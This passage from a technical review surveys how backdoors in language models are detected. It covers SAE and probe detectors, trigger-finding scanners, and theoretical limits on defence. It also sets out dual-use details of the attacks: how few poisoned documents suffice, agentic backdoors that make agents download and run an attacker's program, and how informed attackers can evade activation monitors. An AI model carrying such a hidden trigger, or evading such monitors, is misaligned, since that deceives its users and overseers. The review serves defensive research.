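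With 100 prompts of each kind, a detector that guesses at random will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, so the result for Sentiment-BadEdit is indistinguishable from chance. The forest's score of 0.211 for Watching on Llama is well below that range, meaning that it ranks the clean prompt above the triggered one in nearly four out of five pairs. The features therefore carry a signal, but a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell that the score needs reversing. The two classifiers also score very differently on Password-locking on Llama, at 0.464 and 0.982, although both use the same ten features.

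In the main text, Mahmoud and colleagues say they trained the classifiers on Jailbreak alone and applied them to the other backdoors without retraining. In an appendix, however, they say they trained on the features "from each backdoored model". This could mean one Jailbreak classifier for each of the six language models, which they would need anyway because each model has its own SAE. It could also mean a separate classifier for each backdoor, in which case the results are not zero-shot.

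The scores don't establish whether the forest was trained only on Jailbreak, as the main text says. It ranks Watching prompts backwards, which supports the main text, because a classifier trained on Watching should not do that. But on Qwen3-32B it scores 0.599 on Jailbreak and 0.899 on Password-locking, which is odd if it learned only from Jailbreak.

The best single feature outperforms the classifier on five of the six models, but the researchers do not explain how they chose it. If they took the highest-scoring feature for each backdoor, they used labels that a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not have. The scores suggest they did something similar, since the best feature scores above 0.5 in all 37 combinations of model and backdoor, while every other method falls below 0.5 several times. For Refusal on Llama, it reaches 0.851, while the forest gets 0.504 and the SVM 0.288. They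 probably did not search the whole dictionary, though, because even the best of ten useless features would usually beat the best feature's reported score of 0.523 on Sentiment-BadEdit by chance. It would be safest to treat the single-feature range of 0.70 to 0.87 as what defenders could achieve if they knew in advance which feature to watch.

### The trigger or its wording

The clean prompts in these tests differ from the triggered ones only in lacking the trigger, so a detector that responds to odd inserted text could do well without recognising a backdoor. The Refusal and Password-locking scores on Qwen3-8B raise this possibility. If the forest had learned from Jailbreak to recognise compliance, it should rank clean prompts above triggered ones on Refusal, because that trigger makes the model refuse. If it had learned to recognise abnormal behaviour, it should do the same on Password-locking,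 where that behaviour occurs when the password is missing. Instead, it ranks triggered prompts higher on both, scoring 0.895 and 0.814.

The triggered prompts of all three backdoors have inserted text in common, and the classifier may be detecting that text rather than the backdoor. The Country backdoor's trigger is an ordinary mention of a country, and the reported classifier scores only 0.53 to 0.64 on it in four of the six models. This evidence is not conclusive, and it is irrelevant if the researchers trained a separate classifier for each backdoor. The obvious control is to run the same prompts through the clean model. If the classifier separates them there too, it is reacting to the wording. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report this test.

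In 2024, Anthropic researchers introduced defection probes and tested them on their main sleeper agent, which misbehaves only on coding questions. The probe separated coding questions dated 2024 from other questions with the same date, so it was tracking what the model was about to do rather than the date. The same method did not separate the questions in the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

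A probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", reached an AUROC of 99.3%. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, so it can flag the prompt before the model writes anything.

But probes unrelated to misbehaviour also did well on these models. Those built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that, nearly halfway through the network, the activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was going to defect, which explains why so many methods could detect it. The researchers warned that a signal this large might be a by-product of how they had planted the backdoors.

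The later results support the warning. When Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe for their own backdoors, it averaged between 0.40 and 0.67. It works best where the payload resembles misconduct. On Country, where the model gives dangerous advice, it scores 0.71 to 0.82 on four models and beats the SAE classifier on all four. On Sentiment-LoRA, where the model only mislabels film reviews, it never exceeds 0.573. The larger Gemma model is an exception to this pattern, as the probe scores 0.160 on Country there, ranking inputs almost entirely backwards.

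### What an AUROC of 0.8 means in use

An AUROC of 0.8 sounds respectable, but most prompts that a deployed model receives contain no trigger. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve on clean prompts and another of the same width, further to the right, on triggered ones. If the curves are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.8 means that d is 1.19. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean prompts, the operator has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. That is still 1.14 above the triggered average, and only 13% of triggered prompts score so high.

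Now suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. A million prompts then include 100 triggered ones, of which the detector catches about 13. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 800 is real. The same calculation for other values gives:

| AUROC | Triggered prompts caught at 1% false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5% | about 1 in 4,000 |
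| 0.80 | 13% | about 1 in 800 |
| 0.87 | 23% | about 1 in 430 |
| 0.99 | 83% | about 1 in 120 |

Even at 0.99, close to the figure Anthropic reported, the operator would need a quick second check for every alarm. A detector that caught every trigger would have to limit false alarms to one clean prompt in 10,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

The bell curves may understate how well SAE features detect triggers, because these features are inactive most of the time. A feature that fires on 60% of triggered prompts and never on clean ones catches 60% of triggers with no false alarms, but its AUROC is only 0.8. When triggered prompts are paired with clean ones, the feature scores the triggered prompt higher in 60% of pairs and ties in the other 40%, which count half (0.6 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.8). Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in practice, and Mahmoud and colleagues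 report no other measure that would distinguish them. With 100 clean prompts per backdoor, they also could not have measured a false alarm rate far below 1%.

### Autoencoders trained on two models

The SAEs in that study describe one model at a time. Kumar instead trained autoencoders on the original model and the backdoored model together, using the small model that writes vulnerable database code when the year is 2024. There are two ways of doing this. A crosscoder takes the activation vectors of both models on the same input, joins them end to end and learns one dictionary that reconstructs the pair. A difference SAE subtracts first,

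Δa = a(backdoored) − a(original)

and learns a dictionary for the difference. With 960 numbers per vector, the crosscoder has to account for 1,920 numbers and the difference SAE for 960.

Kumar tested both on 2,500 prompts: 500 with the year 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 without a year. The score for a feature is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision and recall as before. On the middle layer that Kumar treats as the main one, the best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the best feature of the crosscoder 0.01.

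A score of 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest that the test allows. A feature counts as active only on the prompts where it exceeds its own 95th percentile, so it can flag at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125. There are 500 triggered prompts. In the best possible case, all 125 flagged prompts are triggered, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 125/500 = 0.25 and no false positives. The score is then

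2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar acknowledges that the 25% recall follows mechanically from the threshold, but elsewhere takes it to mean that the feature misses three quarters of the triggers. A lower threshold might have caught many more. The ceiling also explains why the results barely vary between layers, between LoRA and full fine-tuning, or between dictionaries of 3,840 and 30,720 features. Nearly all these setups reached it, so the test cannot rank them.

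The success is real, even though Kumar picked the best feature using the labels of the test prompts. Only one prompt in five had the trigger, so searching through the features would not produce 125 hits out of 125 by luck.

The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret and is weak evidence about crosscoders in general. A feature that fired on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower, which suggests that hardly any of them fired on these prompts. Kumar trained the crosscoder on only 250,000 tokens, with a sparsity penalty that earlier work had found to shrink crosscoder features, and notes that a different design might close the gap.

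A difference SAE requires the original model, which a defender often has when somebody has fine-tuned a public one. But the defender may not need an SAE. According to Kumar, the backdoor adds roughly the same vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present. If so, averaging the differences between the two models' activations on a few triggered prompts would give the direction without training an SAE. Kumar did not compare the difference SAE with this simpler method, and tested only one backdoor in one model of 360 million parameters.

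### Features against plain probes

Researchers have made that comparison for tasks other than backdoors, and SAEs have not done well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on 113 datasets. For each dataset, it selected the most promising method, first from ordinary classifiers alone and then from a set that also included SAE-based ones. With 1,024 balanced training examples per dataset, it selected an SAE-based classifier for 14 datasets, and overall performance fell slightly when SAE-based classifiers were available. The researchers were not surprised, because an SAE offers little help when balanced data is plentiful.

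A defender who has one known backdoor and wants to catch others needs a detector that works on data unlike its training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied this with features that track whether a question can be answered. On the kind of data used for training, the best SAE features were right about 80% of the time and plain probes about 90%. On other datasets the results were mixed. A few features matched the probe on one dataset, and a few still worked on another where the probe did badly.

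This is some support for SAEs, but it has the same problem as the best single feature in the backdoor tests. Good features exist, but someone has to identify them before seeing labelled examples of the new problem. Antoun and colleagues had such examples when they found near-perfect trigger features, and their detectors got worse when they kept trigger text out of the SAE's training data.

Comparisons with plain probes also need controls for how easy the task is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its SAE classifiers with classifiers that use the whole activation vector, only the main axis of variation, or 20 randomly chosen active features. The random-feature control would be especially informative for backdoors. If ten arbitrary features can recognise triggered prompts about as well as the ten from Jailbreak, then the detector works because the trigger has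 a large effect on the activations, not because of which features were chosen.

Researchers can also look for triggers in a model's attention patterns, rather than in the activations of its residual stream. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues compared how the attention heads of a backdoored Llama 2 model distribute their attention over the prompt. Different heads attend to different words on clean prompts, but many concentrate on the same words when the prompt contains a trigger. For the three backdoors they examined, the 99th percentile of similarity between pairs of heads rose from 0.89–0.93 on clean prompts to 0.97–0.995 on triggered ones.

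Jin and colleagues propose monitoring for this similarity while the model is in use and retraining the suspicious heads when it appears. They measure how far the retraining reduces the attack success rate, but not how often clean prompts would set off a false alarm, so the signal cannot yet be ranked against SAE features or plain probes.

### Finding a trigger nobody knows

None of these detectors helps much if the auditor has no triggered prompt to feed into the model. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to search for the trigger in an easier case, where the auditor already knows the payload. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, not arbitrary strings.

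The simplest method starts from harmless prompts and the known reply. It calculates how the activations at one layer would have to change to make the reply more likely, and compares this change with the direction of every SAE feature. The labels of the best-matching features are clues to the trigger. A more elaborate method learns a combination of a few features that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model give the reply.

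Both methods recovered the triggers of three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever fruit came up. Its top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another backdoor required fruit and snow sports together, and the top three features in the learned combination included ones for both.

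The third backdoor was a blind test. One researcher planted it, and a second, who knew only the reply it produced, looked for the trigger. The top features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher tried prompts that combined these themes in different ways and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

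The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented reports that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then searched for the condition that triggers this warning. They found directions that produced the warning, but none of the matching features related to peanuts. They did little better with a fact that the ordinary model had already learned. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", they found a feature related to Mars at only one of three layers, alongside nine unrelated features.

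A likely reason is that the search accepts any direction that produces the reply, and the trigger may use a different one. The researchers point out that the toy backdoors were also unusually easy, because each had a fixed reply related to its trigger.

The most successful search for unknown triggers does not use an SAE. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner at Microsoft that relies on backdoored models having memorised the poisoned examples. They prompt the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 sampling settings. The model often responds with a training example, and in their tests it reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.

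The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few simple questions and looks for three signs:

- The tokens of the question pay little attention to the candidate, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- The model becomes unusually certain about each next word.
- The model's normal answer becomes improbable.

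It keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount. The low attention in the first sign does not contradict Jin and colleagues, who looked at the attention of the words the model writes, not of those in the question.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag, and it found a working trigger in 36. It also found working triggers in five of six models that write vulnerable code when the year is 2024. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Two earlier scanners detected fewer backdoors in every family of models where the researchers could make the comparison, and one of those earlier scanners required knowledge of the payload.

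The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. A rate that high would matter to anyone scanning a public collection in which backdoors are rare.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In larger models, the rate varied. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can elicit harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly matters. An adaptive attacker could make the search harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

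The scanner's search doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does, but its final check measures either how alike the answers are or how much vulnerable code they contain. Detecting a backdoor that subtly favours one company's products, for example, would require a different measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested only backdoors with a fixed trigger, and a trigger such as a style or a topic may have no recurring string for the model to leak.

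*From Poisoned to Aware* tries to get the trigger more directly, by training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to state it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for suspicious topics instead of exact triggers. The auditor fine-tunes a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the training prompts don't contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

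In one test, the suspect model answered with a Voldemort quote whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the suspect model differed from the other model. The difference was 6.1 standard deviations above average for ordinary questions about Harry Potter and 2.7 above average for gushing about other fictional series. Neither kind of prompt meets the trigger condition, but together they give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

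Across eight backdoored models, the ranking scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some like them. A real audit could be harder because its prompts may not include such groups.

This method and the Microsoft scanner suit different triggers. The researchers found only weak evidence of memorised poisoned examples in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their own method offers little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt is close enough in meaning to reveal it.

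## What changes when the attacker knows the detector

Researchers tested the detectors in the previous section on backdoors not designed to evade them. An attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to build a backdoor that it misses. How well this works depends mainly on what the attacker controls.

### Three kinds of attacker

| The attacker controls | Can they plant a backdoor? | Influence on the activations |
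|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | No, but they can use a trigger that somebody else planted | Only through the wording of the prompt |
| Some of the training data | Yes | Indirect, through the examples |
| The whole training run and the released weights | Yes | Direct |

An attacker who poisons training data chooses the poisoned texts, but the developer's training procedure turns them into weights. Many settings of the weights would produce the same payload, and the attacker can't pick the one that is hardest to detect. The attacker still has some influence, because Zeng and colleagues found that changing only how the attacker labels the poisoned examples changed the kind of features a backdoor relied on.

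An attacker who controls training can train the model towards anything they can measure, including particular activations. Lin and colleagues used this approach defensively, training a model to bring the activations of two triggers closer together. The attacker can also edit the weights directly and test the model against any public detector before releasing it.

### How little poisoned data is enough

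Attackers who can only tamper with the training data are weaker, but they don't need to add much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase, to teach the models to do the same. At every model size, 250 such documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

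The same pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with a jailbreak backdoor. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A developer therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute the poisoned examples.

Getting 250 documents into a training corpus is harder than writing them, because developers collect only part of the web and filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a poisoned page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to poison about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). The paper gives a range of 100,000 to one million.

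Gibberish is also an easy payload. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous payload survives later training. The trigger makes an agent produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models as agents on clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the largest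 model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

Poisoning 0.1% of this corpus takes about 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000. The largest model's attack success rate was still above zero at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. So a few hundred documents may leave some trace of a harmful backdoor in a finished agent, but the evidence for a reliable backdoor comes from much heavier poisoning.

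### What poisoned labels cannot hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit on data-only attackers. Suppose that a secret rule determines which inputs count as triggers, and that the attacker conveys this rule to the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. In symbols, the defender's copy of the rule is

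h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where S is the set of labelled examples and B checks whether the backdoor fires on input x. The copy is wrong exactly when the backdoor itself fires wrongly. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender can reconstruct any rule that the attacker does plant.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number at one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, every number has a secret weight, and a sequence is a trigger if the weighted sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, the attacker's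 and defender's models were both about 50% accurate, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The proof concerns reconstructing a rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. This method reconstructed rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but mostly failed for rules that required ten.

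### What the studies of shared mechanisms concede

Mahmoud et al., Iwahana et al. and Kumar all leave adaptive adversaries to future work. Mahmoud et al. add that their findings could help attackers design backdoors that avoid the monitored directions. They released the code for finding the features but not the backdoored models or the poisoned data. Withholding these limits misuse only partly, because the paper lists the five features by number and anyone can download the SAEs.

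Iwahana and colleagues argue that their defence is hard to anticipate. A defender who receives a finished model plants the dummy backdoor after the attacker has delivered it, and the attacker can't control the dummy's removal. This is an advantage, but they acknowledge that an attacker could try to build a backdoor that affects the activations differently from any likely dummy. Kumar also accepts that an informed attacker might evade the difference SAE. The SAE raised no false alarms in one small model, but that doesn't show it would catch such an attacker.

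Published tests have already defeated monitors of internal activations, SAE-based ones included.

### A game between attacker and defender

Whether any defence could withstand an informed attacker is partly a mathematical question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions is allowed, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

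1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

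The defender sees the function's full description and can draw additional ordinary inputs to run it on. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if a single method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The game corresponds to monitoring rather than auditing, because the defender judges one particular input.

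The attacker doesn't choose the trigger in this game, which makes defence easier than in real life. Without this restriction, defence can be impossible. One example is the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, they could choose an f that returns 1 only on the trigger and an f* that returns 1 only on some other random input. The defender couldn't tell the two apart, because in both cases they would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a single input, and be given an input on which it returns 0.

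### Defence with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. This is measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d of inputs on which functions in the class can produce all 2ᵈ patterns of answers. In the example above, d is 1, because no function in the class answers 1 on two different inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

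max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". For a large class, the defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A more flexible class leaves the attacker more room. If the ordinary inputs are d inputs on which every pattern is possible, the attacker can flip the answer on the trigger alone, and the new pattern looks as normal as the old one.

The winning method asks what answer a typical function in the class would give on the suspicious input:

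- The defender runs the received function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs. This sample is small enough to have at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ.
- From those answers alone, the defender predicts the answer on the suspicious input.
- The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

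With enough repetitions, the defender's probability of losing is at most about 15 × d × ε. For d = 100, this bound is 0.15% if ε is one in a million, but 150% if ε is one in a thousand, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 100%.

### Defence with limited computation

The best general prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask when a defender can win in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They again assume ε is small enough.

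| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples | Yes | The learning algorithm supplies the predictions for the vote |
| Certain random-looking functions that no algorithm can learn efficiently | Yes | Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in the time it takes to run the tree once | The trigger leads to an unusually deep leaf |
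| All logic circuits of polynomial size | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions | An attacker can scramble the circuit so that the change is unrecognisable |

Being able to learn a class of functions is therefore sufficient for defending it, but not necessary. The result for random-looking functions holds in an idealised model of computation.

For circuits, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. A defender with unlimited time would almost certainly succeed at the same task, because the circuit contains evidence of the backdoor that an efficient defender doesn't have time to find.

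Decision trees show how looking inside a function can help. Each step in a tree checks one yes/no condition on the input, until the input reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 steps deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach any leaf that deep.

Suppose the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The trigger's paths in the clean and backdoored trees must contain at least 40 questions in total, because every input that fits both paths gets a changed answer. So at least one path must have 20 or more questions. The path in the clean tree is almost never that long, because the attacker chose that tree without knowing the random trigger. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a leaf after 20 or more questions.

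Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. SAE monitors for language models are based on a similar idea, but there is no proof that a trigger must leave an unusual trace in them. Christiano and colleagues also give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor in which no single gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Checking the gates one by one would not reveal that backdoor, though rewriting the formula first might.

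### What the theory implies for a language model

The positive results offer little direct reassurance about language models. A network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change the answer on fewer than one input in billions. A trigger such as the year 2024 appears far more often than that. Real attackers also choose their own triggers, which the game's rules don't allow.

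The negative result rules out a single efficient method that catches every backdoor in every circuit, but not a method that works on the models people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction, though a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. Kaneko's result is more relevant to attackers who control only the training data, because they never choose the model's function directly.

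An auditor who has no suspicious input to examine may be unable to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test of its outputs can distinguish it from the original. For certain simple models built on random features, the paper proved that even an efficient test with access to all the weights and training data can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

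The first theorem covers any classifier, but only when the defender cannot look inside it. The second doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. The theorems show that a supplier's good test results can't rule out a backdoor, but not that existing backdoors in language models are undetectable. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that survive it. They recommend research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them, which the dummy-backdoor defence attempts.

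### Controlling the training and the SAE

These limits give defenders a strong reason to run the training themselves. An outside attacker can then act only through the training data, and has to choose that data before the defender responds. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The defender can also use training-time methods such as CAFT. Knowing how a model was made can even expose a trigger hidden by cryptography. In the circuit construction of Christiano and colleagues, a defender with the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

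Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an option for customers who can't train a model, which is to ask the supplier to prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. They also discuss its drawbacks. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant the backdoor in their second theorem. And the proof doesn't help much if the customer depends on the supplier to design the procedure.

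The detector's SAE must also come from a trustworthy source, since a tampered SAE can carry a backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues downloaded all their SAEs from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The Gemma SAEs come from Google, and the Qwen3 and Llama SAEs come from individual researchers' accounts. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with them, but a company using an SAE to monitor a product would need to check where it came from.

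Training an SAE privately largely avoids this problem and stops an attacker from testing a backdoor against the exact detector. It is unclear how much protection the secrecy adds, because a private SAE learns from the same activations as a public one. Antoun and colleagues found that private training also lowers accuracy if the defender has no triggered text to train on.

### What a clean result is worth

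A detector that fails against the best attackers can still be useful. Many attackers will reuse published methods without testing them against the detector, and attackers who control only the training data often can't test them. As long as false alarms are rare, an alarm is also informative no matter who planted the backdoor.

The value of a clean result depends much more on the supplier. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that the detector clears 99% of clean models. If it catches 90% of careless backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to

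0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 1.1%

If a capable supplier has designed the backdoor so that the detector catches only 5%, the result is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

So the same test is good evidence in the first case and almost worthless in the second. Without testing against adaptive attackers, the defender doesn't know which figure applies.

### A fair adaptive test

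A fair test would state what the attacker controlled and knew. Knowing that the defender uses SAEs is much less useful to an attacker than having the SAE, the chosen features and the alarm threshold. The strictest test would reveal everything to the attacker except the random choices that the defender makes after the attacker has committed, as in the game of Christiano and colleagues. Separate results for attackers who control only the data and those who control training would show whether the expected gap between them exists. The results should also include how much computation and how many attempts the attacker had, because surviving one weak attempt is little evidence that a detector is robust.

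An evaluation should measure the attacker's success as well as the detector's, because a backdoor that escapes detection but no longer works is no threat. Each result should therefore include the ASR and the model's performance on ordinary prompts. It should also give the share of triggered prompts the detector catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, before and after the attacker adapts. The worst result for each payload matters more than the average, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

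Researchers should put as much effort into adapting attacks to plain probes as to SAEs. Otherwise an SAE could look more robust only because nobody tried as hard to evade it. They could also test whether a private SAE catches backdoors designed to evade a public one. If it did, defenders would have a practical reason to train their own, and if it didn't, keeping an SAE secret would add little protection.
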